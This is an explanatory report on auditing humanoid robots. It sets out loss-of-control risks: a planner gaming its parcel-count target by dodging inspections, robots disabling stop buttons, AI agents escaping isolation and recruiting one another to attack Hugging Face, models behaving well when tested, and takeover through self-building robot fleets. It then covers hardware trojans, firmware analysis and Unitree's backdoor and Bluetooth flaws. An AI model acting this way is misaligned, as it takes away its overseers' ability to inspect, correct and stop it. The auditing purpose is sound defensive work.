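An AI is misaligned when it pursues a goal that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment could lead to a gradual loss of control. For example, developers might train a planning model to maximise a measurable target, such as parcels moved per hour. If the model schedules work better than people do, a company might let it direct the whole fleet. Pausing robots for inspection lowers the parcel count, so a model that pursues the count has a reason to avoid pauses. It might begin by scheduling inspections for the robots least likely to fail them, and later use the robots to keep people away from the machinery.

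The trouble would probably come from a planning model of this kind rather than the vision-language-action model inside each robot. A planner can set tasks for thousands of robots over several weeks, while a model that only turns the current camera image into the next movement has little opportunity to scheme.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for robot safety, argue that a body makes a misaligned AI more dangerous in several ways. One is that physical actions are often irreversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot undo an injury. The harm may also come later, as when a robot hands a knife to a toddler. Safety standards limited to immediate harm on impact would not cover this, because the robot has hit nobody.

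Robots with hands might also alter themselves or one another. A robot could unplug a sensor or disable the stop button of the robot next to it, whereas a chatbot cannot touch the computer it runs on. An auditor can already check part of this risk by testing whether the hands can reach the stop buttons, the battery catches and the covers over the safety circuits. Today's robots would struggle with many of these tasks, but the list should again assume a better model.

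Shutting down robots is also harder when they are scattered across homes, hospitals and warehouses. If 10,000 robots in 10,000 homes stop obeying remote commands, a hundred technicians who each visit eight homes a day will need twelve and a half days to switch them all off. The maker could keep a permanent connection to every robot for emergencies, but Alt and colleagues point out that this creates security and privacy risks.

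They present these arguments as their current intuitions and offer no experiment in which an AI did any of this with a robot. The best evidence that many copies of an AI can act together without permission comes from software. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes agents recruiting others and persuading some to abandon their own tasks for a shared project.

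An auditor of robots can learn from this case that separating the copies on paper is not enough, and that an argument that persuades one copy may well persuade hundreds. But much of the case does not apply to robots. The agents could exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes a humanoid to cross a room. They were also working on the same test, so they had the same reason to cheat, while the robots in a fleet may be doing different jobs, such as cleaning a hotel, carrying parts or greeting visitors. A robot whose model outputs only movements cannot write to another robot. A humanoid that left its post to join other robots in a conspiracy would have to walk to them in view of people, and its battery would last only two hours.

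Two robots that take orders from the same cloud planner can coordinate without exchanging messages, because the planner controls both. The auditor should therefore look for work orders that no person or approved schedule created, messages on a channel that nobody set up, and gaps in the logs. The operator should keep those logs where the planning model cannot edit them. More testing may not show whether the fleet is under control, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well during it.

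### Robots that build robots

A misaligned AI with a fleet of a fixed size could do only a limited amount of harm, but that limit would disappear if the robots could make more robots. Alt and colleagues call the rapid growth of a self-reproducing robot economy an "industrial explosion". Each new robot would add to the workforce that makes the next ones. Robots would first assemble other robots from bought parts, then make the parts, and then build and run the factories, mines and power stations that production depends on.

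A fleet of robots that builds more robots would grow like compound interest. Suppose that making one robot, including all its parts, takes 2,000 hours of work, and that a robot with fresh batteries can work 20 hours a day. One robot could then build another every 100 days. If 10,000 robots did only this, and the new robots joined the work at the end of each 100 days, the fleet would double each time and pass 10 million after ten doublings, in less than three years.

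Now suppose people still have to do 1% of the work, or 20 hours per robot. The first doubling takes about 350 full-time workers, but the tenth takes roughly 180,000. Growth would stall unless the company could hire and train people as fast as the fleet grew, or automate the last 1% too. A steady fall in the human hours needed per robot, including hours in the supply chain, is therefore the sign that an industrial explosion has begun. Rising output alone is weak evidence, because makers are already shipping far more humanoids than in 2025 while people still run the factories.

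An AI that took over and got rid of people would also lose the workers who keep its power stations running, so *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* treats robots that need no human help as the central requirement. It names chip factories as the main difficulty and guesses, without a calculation, that building the infrastructure might take about a year. It also acknowledges that people could see ordinary robots and factories being built and attack them before they were finished.

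### How far the objections hold

Experts disagree widely about how close this is. In the interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks they will more likely than not have this ability within ten years. Lee, a journalist who covers self-driving cars and robots, puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

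Lee points out that robots can dance but still have trouble picking something up without crushing it, because they lack the dense touch sensors of a human hand. Cotra replies that their software is probably a bigger weakness than their bodies. The *Inspect Robots* tests, in which a newer AI model did better with a two-armed robot, partly support her view, but only for simple tasks. The objection that robots are too clumsy depends on the current state of robotics, and a software update could weaken it.

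Wear and repair are likely to hold robots back for longer. A human body can work for decades and heals small cuts, while a robot may have to go back to the factory when a motor in its elbow wears out, since a software update can't fix it. Lee cites Starship, whose simple delivery robots already worked well when he saw them six years earlier but have still not spread everywhere. Better engineering could make robots durable, though, so wear is mainly a reason to expect slower growth.

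Another objection is that an AI would find it easier to use people than robots. This is true today, when an AI that needed a parcel moved could pay or persuade someone far more easily than operate a humanoid. The advantage will shrink as robots become cheaper and more skilled. The objection is also only partly reassuring, because people may obey the AI. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society by giving orders to people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But people can still refuse or go to the police.

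Dependence on human supply chains is the objection most likely to still hold as robotics improves. A chip factory relies on thousands of workers who know things that aren't in any manual, such as which settings keep one particular machine running. Lee thinks that if all of them vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the industry. Someone also has to be on site when a machine breaks down in a Chilean mine, and a good robot hand in a laboratory doesn't help there. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on the workers' knowledge because it is profitable. She may be right about chip factories, but the incentive is weaker for the thousands of smaller companies that supply them.

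Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track the number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only that many. The supply-chain objection would then fail well before robots could do every job.

These objections give little reason to dismiss the other routes to losing control. Even a clumsy robot can block a corridor, get worse at avoiding people after an update, or become something a business depends on.

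### Slow dependence

A company can lose control of its robots by gradually coming to depend on them, even without a fault or a hostile AI. For example, it first uses robots for the dullest part of a job and keeps its staff. The robots prove cheaper, so it stops replacing workers who leave. It then rebuilds the workplace around the machines, with narrower aisles or controls that a robot hand can grip. After a few years, the remaining staff no longer know how to do the work by hand, and the building is no longer suited to doing it that way. The company still has the legal right to switch the robots off, but doing so would halt work it depends on.

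Alt and colleagues say that this redesign has already happened in warehouses and ports. They compare it to cities that planners built around the car and that are now hard to change back. Robots' poor hands may speed up the redesign. Lee remarks that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if someone gave the world's machines bigger knobs.

Dependence on a fleet makes every other failure harder to correct. Suppose a warehouse that supplies a city's pharmacies once employed 200 people and now employs 20 alongside its robots. The pharmacies hold three days of stock, and hiring and training enough people to replace the robots would take 30 days. If the maker announces a dangerous fault that takes two weeks to repair, the managers will be tempted to keep the faulty robots running, because stopping them would leave patients without medicine after about three days.

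Wuhan had not reached this point when its robotaxis halted. After the mass halt, Baidu's robotaxis stayed off the roads for more than three months, and most sat under covers in remote car parks, according to 凤凰网科技. The city could leave them there because people still had other ways to get around. If the robotaxis had replaced most of the city's taxi and bus drivers, the authorities would have been under heavy pressure to let the robotaxis back within days.

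Armies might find it hardest to return decisions to people, because their choices depend on what their rivals do. A general can insist that a person approve every attack, but if the enemy's robots fire within seconds, waiting for approval may mean losing. Neither side can then safely go back to slower human decisions unless the other does too. Humanoid soldiers are still at an early stage. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a video in which Phantom, a humanoid from the American company Foundation, loads a mortar but moves gingerly.

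An organisation is becoming more dependent on its robots if the time it could manage without them is getting shorter. An auditor can ask each large operator how long it could manage, and when staff last worked a full day with the robots switched off. If nobody has tried this for a year, the operator's estimate is a guess. If the time is shorter than a serious repair would take, the auditor should record that the operator can no longer stop the fleet for long enough to fix it.

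## Choosing units to examine and opening the hardware

An auditor who has listed the possible harms knows which parts of a robot to examine, but still has to obtain some robots and take them apart. Where the robots come from affects how useful the findings are.

### Robots from a dealer or from the maker

A maker that supplies robots for an audit could avoid a batch with a questionable part, or swap the part before shipping. Even an honest maker is likely to send robots its staff have checked with unusual care. Buying anonymously from dealers prevents both problems, because the maker can't tell which customer is the auditor. The maker could then hide an alteration from the auditor only by leaving it out of every robot on general sale.

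One drawback of buying robots anonymously is that the maker provides no documents or explanations. A dealer or courier may also have opened the box, so the auditor can't be sure who installed a suspicious part, although photographs of the seals on arrival help a little. Twenty robots from one shop probably come from one production batch, so the auditor learns less about the fleet from them than from twenty bought in different countries and months. The anonymity ends when a robot connects to the maker's cloud service, which can register its serial number and location and send it different software, so the auditor should examine the hardware before the robot goes online.

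An auditor who buys robots anonymously can't get the maker's help beforehand, but can recover some of it by asking for documents afterward. The auditor records the robots' serial numbers and photographs their circuit boards, and only then asks the maker for the parts lists and design files of those units. The maker might refuse or send false documents, but it can't change hardware that the auditor already holds.

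### How many robots to open

The number depends on the share of robots that someone has altered, p, and on the chance that inspecting an altered robot reveals the alteration, s. A robot picked at random has a chance of ps of producing a finding and a chance of 1 − ps of producing none. The chance that n robots all produce none is (1 − ps)ⁿ. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of missing the alteration sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

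n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps)

When ps is small, the answer is close to 3 divided by ps. The costs below use the $16,000 launch price of Unitree's G1 and leave out labour.

| Share altered (p) | Chance that an inspection finds it (s) | Robots to open | Cost of the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 | $80,000 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 | $4.8 million |
| 1% | 50% | 598 | $9.6 million |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | $47.9 million |

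If the auditor opens 299 robots and finds no alterations, some of the others may still be altered. The result means only that, if 1% or more of the fleet were altered, a sample of this size would be clean less than one time in twenty.

Factories use similar arithmetic to check goods, but they usually tolerate a few faulty items. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019), which deals with measuring instruments under European law, describes plans that accept a batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. When auditors check robots for hidden functions, that number should be zero, because even one altered robot is evidence that someone is tampering with them.

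The formula assumes an unlimited fleet. In a real fleet the auditor never opens the same robot twice, which slightly raises the chance of finding an altered one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact formula for a finite number of items. If k of N robots are altered and inspection is perfect, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is 1 − C(N−k, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 altered robots in a fleet of 10,000, the auditor has to open about 2,600, more than a quarter of the fleet, for a 95% chance of finding at least one, at a cost of over $41 million.

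Inspectors of other large fleets face the same trade-off. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) simulates spacecraft that check 7,852 Starlink satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. Checking every satellite within five years, with a 90% chance of detecting a warhead, would take 69 inspector craft of the type that flies alongside its targets. Checking a random tenth would take 17, but would have only a 37% chance of finding at least one of five hidden warheads.

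A small sample is enough to find a hidden function that the maker builds into every robot, as the top row of the table shows. Sampling the whole fleet works poorly against a targeted alteration. Someone who wants to spy on one ministry needs to alter only the ministry's robots, and if those never pass through a shop, an anonymous buyer can't get one. The ministry would do better to inspect its own delivery. If it receives 50 robots and ten of them are altered, it has to open 12 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one, compared with 2,600 if it sampled the whole fleet. It can also weigh all 50 and test every battery without damaging them.

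The calculation for s = 50% assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently, as when a tired technician overlooks half of what is there. But often the method can't reveal a certain kind of alteration, so every inspection fails and opening 598 robots achieves no more than opening one. When looking for a design-wide function, the auditor should spend money on a different method of inspection before buying more robots. Even opening the whole fleet may not be enough when inspection is imperfect. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) models searches in which the inspector may fail to recognise the item. If the fleet contains one altered robot and an inspection recognises it half the time, inspecting every robot once leaves a 50% chance of missing it.

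### The pagers in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded at the same time. Reuters' *How Israel’s bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024) describes an explosive charge inside the battery pack and a detonator without metal parts. The pagers, and walkie-talkies that exploded the next day, killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Two Western security sources told Reuters that the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad had led the operation.

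When the pagers arrived in February, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. The explosive charge was apparently part of the design, so a larger sample would not have helped. A single pager would have been enough with a method able to detect the charge, but the scanners had almost no chance of revealing it.

Measuring how much power the pager's battery held might have revealed the explosive. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the pack, and battery experts told Reuters that the pack held only a fraction of the power normal for its 35-gram weight. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries drained faster than expected, but it was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

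An auditor can apply the same check to a robot. Suppose a battery pack weighs 3 kilograms and comparable packs store 180 watt-hours per kilogram. The pack should deliver about 540 watt-hours. If it delivers 400, nearly 0.8 kilograms is unexplained. Old or low-quality cells could account for that, so the auditor should open a pack before drawing a conclusion. Because Hezbollah had the warning sign and went ahead anyway, the audit plan should also state in advance that delivery will stop if there is an unexplained difference this large.

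Paperwork did not protect Hezbollah either. The agents sold the pager under an established Taiwanese brand and created online shops and forum posts for its battery, so that anyone who looked up the battery would find something. The brand's website showed the model but offered no way to buy it. An auditor who bought one of the brand's ordinary pagers would have learned nothing about Hezbollah's. A robot version that only one customer can buy therefore deserves closer inspection than the standard model.

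### Comparing the parts with the documents

To tear down a robot, a technician removes its covers, photographs every circuit board, and looks up the chip markings in public catalogues. The auditor then compares the results with the maker's parts list, or with the data sheet if the maker provides no list. This can reveal extra radios, memory chips and connectors. The work needs only ordinary tools and takes perhaps several days for the first robot and less for each later one. The electronics usually survive, but opening a sealed joint can ruin its seals and calibration, so the robot should not go back to work among people.

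Undeclared memory is easy to overlook because it transmits nothing. Suppose a robot contains 64 gigabytes more than its data sheet lists. Compressed video at 2 megabits per second fills 0.9 gigabytes an hour, so the extra memory could hold about 71 hours of recordings. If the robot runs three hours a day, that is more than three weeks of footage, which it could store until it next had a connection, possibly through an undeclared radio.

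An undeclared radio is not always a backdoor, as a dispute over solar inverters shows. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into a form the grid can use. The report, reprinted in The Watch, a journal for military and security readers, said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Its two anonymous sources declined to name the makers or say how many devices had been found. The security specialist Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

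The US Department of Energy's national laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters. Two differed from their documents, but the department judged the differences harmless and unintentional, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). As one explanation, the department said that documents often list only the communication features the maker has switched on. A chip with unused Wi-Fi would then look like a secret radio to anyone comparing it with the paperwork. The department gave its report to some energy companies but did not publish it (Groom, Reuters, February 2026).

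This weakens the original story but doesn't disprove it. It is still unclear whether the laboratories examined the models that the anonymous experts had taken apart, and the published accounts of their work don't cover the batteries. The sample was also small. Even with random selection and perfect inspection, 30 clean results would show only, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 9.5% of the inverters had been altered. If 1% of inverters had a malicious radio, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them 74% of the time.

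Europe's evidence is similarly thin. In May 2025 Reuters reported unexplained components on circuit boards imported for Denmark's energy network, and the industry group that disclosed them did not know whether anyone had bad intentions. According to pv magazine, the group later said the boards were unrelated to solar inverters. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) states there is no known case of Chinese-made inverters shutting down part of a European grid. Governments have acted on the risk anyway, and the United States has since barred new foreign models of connected inverters.

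A robot auditor should expect harmless discrepancies too. Two inverters out of 30 is about 7%, and a humanoid contains far more electronics than an inverter. If seven robot models in a hundred had a harmless undeclared radio and one had a malicious radio, only one in eight of the radios found would be malicious. The auditor should report an undeclared radio immediately but call it a backdoor only after checking whether it has power, an antenna and software that uses it.

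### Looking inside the circuit boards

A circuit board has several layers of copper wiring, but a camera shows only the outside. X-ray tomography combines X-ray pictures from many angles into a three-dimensional image, which can reveal a component under a metal shield or a connection between two chips that the circuit diagram leaves out. It won't reveal a changed transistor, because the smallest parts of a modern chip measure tens of nanometres or less. Commercial laboratory machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026).

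X-raying leaves a board in one piece, and engineers often describe it as non-destructive, but *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025), a study of iPhone chips, classes it as destructive because of the radiation. A ministry that wanted to use robots after X-raying them would first have to test whether the dose harms their chips. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, estimate that X-ray tomography and destructive analysis take days to weeks per device. That is short enough to examine one robot's radio and main boards, but too long to examine every board in a fleet.

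### Hardware trojans and chip imaging

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip or circuit. It might leak a cryptographic key or shut the chip down when a certain signal arrives. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a trojan that stays inactive until triggered, and a software update cannot remove it. Chips consist largely of logic cells, small standard blocks that each carry out a simple operation. A trojan may add or replace only a handful of cells among millions.

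Finding those cells requires an electron microscope. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on chip analysis, describes the usual process. A laboratory removes the chip's package with acid or by machine, exposes the circuit layer by layer and photographs each layer in small tiles. Software joins the tiles and identifies the wires and transistors. The process destroys the chip, and the laboratory often cuts up another one beforehand to measure its layers. The equipment costs millions of dollars.

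*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, measured how well imaging finds small changes in chips. The study used four chips from successive manufacturing generations. One team added or replaced logic cells at random positions to create ten differences between each chip and its design file. Another team photographed the chips from the back and used software to compare the images with the files.

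| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three it missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The 517 false alarms are manageable, since a person spending two minutes on each could check them all in about 17 hours.

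These chips were small, though. Photographing just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours. At that rate, a processor of 100 square millimetres would take about five months, and a motor controller of 4 square millimetres about six days. Thummala and colleagues point out that investigators seldom examine such minor controllers closely, even though they may enforce safety limits. In a humanoid, the chips in the joints and the chip that checks firmware at start-up are therefore better candidates for imaging than the main processor.

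*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same images and improved the detection rate by comparing the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. The software found every change that the 2023 team had introduced. It also raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but not on the 65 nm chip, where bright specks in the images looked like connections.

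The perfect score on random changes in the same paper is not very reassuring, because a real attacker would pick replacements that are hard to see. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of 28 nm cells that do different things but that their software could not tell apart, and at least one nearly identical pair in each of the older generations. When they simulated swaps within the most similar 28 nm pairs, the software missed most of them. They then designed a trojan that makes a small processor give every program the highest level of access. It required replacing two cells in a 28 nm version of the processor and three in a 65 nm version. They did not manufacture the altered chip, and other kinds of imaging or electrical tests might still expose it. But an inspection that relied on this type of image would have s close to zero for such a trojan, however many chips the laboratory photographed.

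Both studies also assume that the original design contains no trojan and that someone tampers with it later, for example at the factory that produces the chip. If the robot's maker ordered the trojan, the design file contains it too, and the image of the chip matches the file. Comparing chips with design files can therefore rule out tampering by the maker's suppliers, but it can't rule out a trojan that the maker ordered.

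### Measuring a chip from outside

Auditors can use electrical side-channel measurements to look for the effects of a change without opening the chip. A chip's power use varies slightly with every operation, so altered circuits or software can leave a different pattern. An auditor who also plans to image the chip has to take the electrical measurements first, because imaging destroys it.

Thummala and colleagues propose measuring a chip's power use as a quick check between basic function tests and laboratory analysis. They recorded the power use of a common microcontroller as it performed the same encryption thousands of times. They then trained a neural network on recordings from the unaltered version so that it could flag anything unusual. The equipment is cheap and the test doesn't damage the chip, so a buyer could in principle test every robot and send only the suspicious boards for imaging.

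The method can detect only what happens during the test. Thummala and colleagues included a hidden command that returned a secret value as a control. Encryption never activates this command, so power measurements should not reveal it. A trojan that isn't triggered during the test poses the same problem. The researchers also changed only the firmware, even for the alteration meant to represent a hardware trojan, so the experiment is weaker evidence about altered circuits.

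Side-channel analysis can also miss small trojans. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that it typically detects trojans as small as a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design, or roughly 150 to 1,500 cells on a chip with 1.5 million. Methods developed since then may do better, but a trojan of ten altered cells would be far below that range.

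False alarms become likely when a machine has many small computers to test. Thummala and colleagues suggest setting the test so that it wrongly flags 1% to 5% of good devices. If a humanoid has thirty joint controllers and the errors are independent, about 26% of unaltered robots would have at least one flagged controller at the 1% rate, and about 79% would at the 5% rate. The auditor can repeat the measurements or raise the threshold for flagging a controller, but a higher threshold also lets more altered controllers pass.

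### Working without a reference unit

Puschner and colleagues had the design files to compare their chips with, and Thummala and colleagues had firmware they had compiled themselves. Someone auditing a finished robot may have neither, and may also lack a reference unit.

When the auditor instead compares suspect robots with one another, a difference may be innocent. If a laboratory images the radio chips from six robots and five match, the sixth may contain a trojan or may be a newer version from the same supplier. The auditor can often tell which from the chip's production date.

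Many of a robot's chips are catalogue parts that the auditor can also buy from an independent distributor. Comparing a separately bought copy with the chip in the robot can expose a change that the robot's maker or a courier made. It can't expose a trojan that the chip's manufacturer put into every copy, and it doesn't help with a chip that the robot's maker designed for itself.

For a custom chip, the laboratory has to work out the circuit's purpose from the images alone. Karadağ and colleagues report a widening gap between academic methods and modern chips. They tested the tools and data that accompanied 30 of the 187 papers and could reproduce the key results of only seven. An auditor should therefore be cautious when a laboratory claims to have fully understood a modern processor, and should first ask the laboratory to find changes planted in a similar chip as a test.

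Removing a suspicious part is sometimes easier than proving it harmless. If a robot works normally without an undeclared modem, an operator can remove the modem from every unit. The main processor can't be removed, so a buyer who can't verify it has to limit what the robot could do under someone else's control, for instance by keeping the robot out of sensitive rooms.

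## Reading the firmware and recording what the robot transmits

Even if a robot's hardware is sound, the robot can still send recordings to a stranger or follow a stranger's commands, because software controls its radios and motors. To look for such functions, an auditor copies the firmware, lists the programs and cryptographic keys in it, works out what the most important programs do, and records what the robot transmits. The auditor then compares the results with what the maker has told buyers.

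### Copying the firmware

Many makers distribute updates as files that an auditor can download or intercept on the way to the robot. This costs almost nothing and leaves the robot intact. But an update file contains only what the maker chose to send, so it would not include a program that somebody installed at the factory or during shipping. The auditor has to read the robot's own memory chips to find such a program, which means opening the robot and sometimes removing a chip. Doing both is worthwhile because a program that is in the robot but in no update needs an explanation.

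Comparing firmware between robots costs much less than comparing chips. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different hash. If an auditor hashes every program in fifty robots with the same software version, a program altered in only one robot will have a different hash from the other forty-nine copies. Comparing hashes won't reveal a hidden function that is in all fifty, so somebody has to find it by reading the programs.

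Encryption can get in the way at every stage, though it rarely hides everything.

| Stage | What encryption can hide | What usually stays visible |
|---|---|---|
| Update file | Programs and settings | Size, version and release date |
| Memory chip | Programs, settings and stored recordings | The first start-up code |
| Settings files | Server addresses, the list of programs to start | File names, the program that decrypts them |
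| Network traffic | The contents of messages | Destination, timing and amount of data |

The robot has to decrypt its programs before running them and assemble each message before encrypting it, so an auditor who controls its main computer can copy both while they are readable. Getting that control may be difficult, because a well-protected robot will not start modified software, whether an auditor or a criminal modified it. Without the maker's help, an auditor may have to exploit a security flaw.

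### Listing the programs and keys

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, copied its files and found that one master program controls 26 background programs and commands. Twenty-two start automatically, three are for testing, and the maker has disabled one. An auditor should examine the other four too, because an update or a remote command might start them.

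The auditor records what starts each program, what it connects to and what it is allowed to change. The auditor also records what each key unlocks and whether other robots have the same key. Two robots are enough to check this. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so if two robots bought in different countries have the same key, the maker has almost certainly put it in many more.

Reading all the software is rarely possible. Firmware is machine code, which an analyst has to turn back into something like the original program with a tool called a decompiler. The G1's master program is 9.2 megabytes. Each instruction for its processor takes 4 bytes, so the file could hold up to 2.3 million. Reading that many at two seconds each would take an analyst nearly 1,300 hours, or 32 working weeks, for this program alone.

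Analysts therefore start with code that could do harm, such as code that opens network connections or reads the microphone, and trace what can activate it. Unitree made this easier by leaving more than 12,000 internal names in the master program. Another maker might have removed them. Analysts will miss a hidden function if it is in code they don't trace.

### Recording the traffic

To record traffic, the auditor connects the robot to a network that keeps a copy of everything passing through it. Bluetooth and cellular signals need separate receivers. The auditor should record the robot standing idle in an empty room, and again while it walks, works and has people talking near it. Even when encryption hides the contents, the amount of data can indicate what the robot is sending. If a robot sends 3 kilobits a second in an empty room and 2 megabits a second whenever people come in, it is probably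 sending video.

Short recordings usually miss rare transmissions. If a robot uploads stored footage once a week at an unpredictable time, a ten-minute recording has about one chance in a thousand of catching it, and a full day's recording about one in seven. Leaving the equipment on for several weeks takes little extra effort and would catch a weekly upload, but it would still miss an upload that happens only in a particular building.

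### The Go1's remote-access service

Researchers have published more about Unitree's robots than about any other maker's. Mayoral-Vilches explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that this is mainly because the robots are available and affordable. So the number of findings doesn't show that Unitree's security is worse than that of makers whose robots are hard to buy.

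The earliest major finding concerns the Go1, an armless robot dog that Unitree released in 2021. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre were tinkering with their own Go1s when they found a program that opened a tunnel, a connection that lets someone outside reach a device behind a firewall. Anyone with the right access key could use the tunnel to control the robot and reach other devices on its owner's network. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), a public web interface also showed where Go1s were and let strangers watch the cameras of those online.

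*CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from the hacker group AHA! in Austin, Texas, classes the service as "hidden functionality" because the robot's documentation did not mention it and owners had no chance to refuse it. According to the advisory, Unitree received the first warning about a suspected backdoor in December 2023, in a message on Twitter. Makris and Finisterre published their full findings in March 2025, and Unitree withdrew the key within days, almost sixteen months after the first warning.

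Unitree replied that this was a vulnerability, not a backdoor, because a backdoor requires concealment and intent. In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it pointed out that owners could log in with a default password and see the tunnel's files. The company said the service existed to demonstrate remote control to customers, and that terms on its website mentioned the security risks. It blamed hackers who had illegally obtained the key, which an outside cloud provider managed, and said it had shut the service down completely on 29 March 2025.

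The argument about concealment is only partly convincing. Someone planting a secret backdoor would probably not install a commercial product under its own name, but being able to find a file by searching the robot's computer is not the same as being told by the maker what the robot does. Unitree also said that the Go1 is offline by default, which is compatible with SecurityWeek's report that the tunnel became active once the robot detected an internet connection. An owner who connected the robot for some other reason would have opened the tunnel without knowing it.

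John Moolenaar, the congressman who chairs the US House committee on China, called the service an "intentional and dangerous breach" of national security. Makris, who had examined the robot, told Axios he could not say whether Unitree had meant to spy or whether the cause was "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming".

### What the G1 transmitted

Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security, and his G1 report recommends defending robots with a kind of AI that Alias develops. This is a reason to check his conclusions against his measurements, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

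Mayoral-Vilches placed a probe on the G1's computer that copied messages just before the robot encrypted them, and ran it for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting. Every 300 seconds it sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes containing its battery voltages, joint positions and temperatures, body tilt and a list of its programs. He found no notice to the owner and no way to opt out.

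The report's abstract states that the G1 also transmits audio and visual data. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a shorter account of the same work, says the researchers' limited inspection could not confirm this. They saw the robot's microphones feeding a continuous audio stream inside the robot, and they found software that could send video to a cloud service. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, calls the G1 a "highly mobile collection device", but the developer documentation it draws on shows what the robot could record, not what it sends.

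The published byte counts make video unlikely, at least on those two connections. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes:

187,378 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,500 bits per second

Video compressed to 2 megabits a second would use that many bytes in three-quarters of a second. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 megabits a second for the same connection, about 400 times the average calculated from the byte count. The higher figure may be the speed during short bursts.

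Three reports of 4.6 kilobytes make about 14 kilobytes, less than a tenth of what the main server received, and the rest still needs an explanation. The byte counts also leave out the chatbot program's separate connection to a third server. An auditor who repeated the test should identify the remaining data and include the chatbot's connection before calling the traffic harmless.

Unitree responded on 29 September 2025. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports the company's statement that its robots are designed for offline use and that, when connected, they send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. Unitree also promised to improve how it manages permissions. Battery voltages and joint temperatures count as "health status", but joint positions and a list of running programs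 fit less well. Mayoral-Vilches places the servers within China's network infrastructure. The G1's settings contain one server address for China and another for everywhere else, which is more consistent with Unitree's account, although an address doesn't show who reads the data after it arrives.

The study also shows how encryption can protect a maker from its customers. Unitree encrypted the G1's settings files in two layers. The outer layer used the same key in every G1, and Mayoral-Vilches recovered it. The inner layer depends on each robot's hardware, and he failed to remove it in more than 500 attempts. He rated the robot's security B+ and called it probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. His comparison with the rest of the industry credits the G1 with "no hardcoded secrets", which contradicts his discovery of the shared key.

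He then ran Alias's AI agent on the robot to look for weaknesses in Unitree's servers. The agent found a private key that any program on the robot could read. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not use the key to log in, so their warning that it could compromise the whole service is untested.

### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. The robots all protected this feature with the same key, and anyone nearby who knew it could take full control. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, because they share firmware. An auditor who finds a flaw in one model should therefore test the maker's other models for it.

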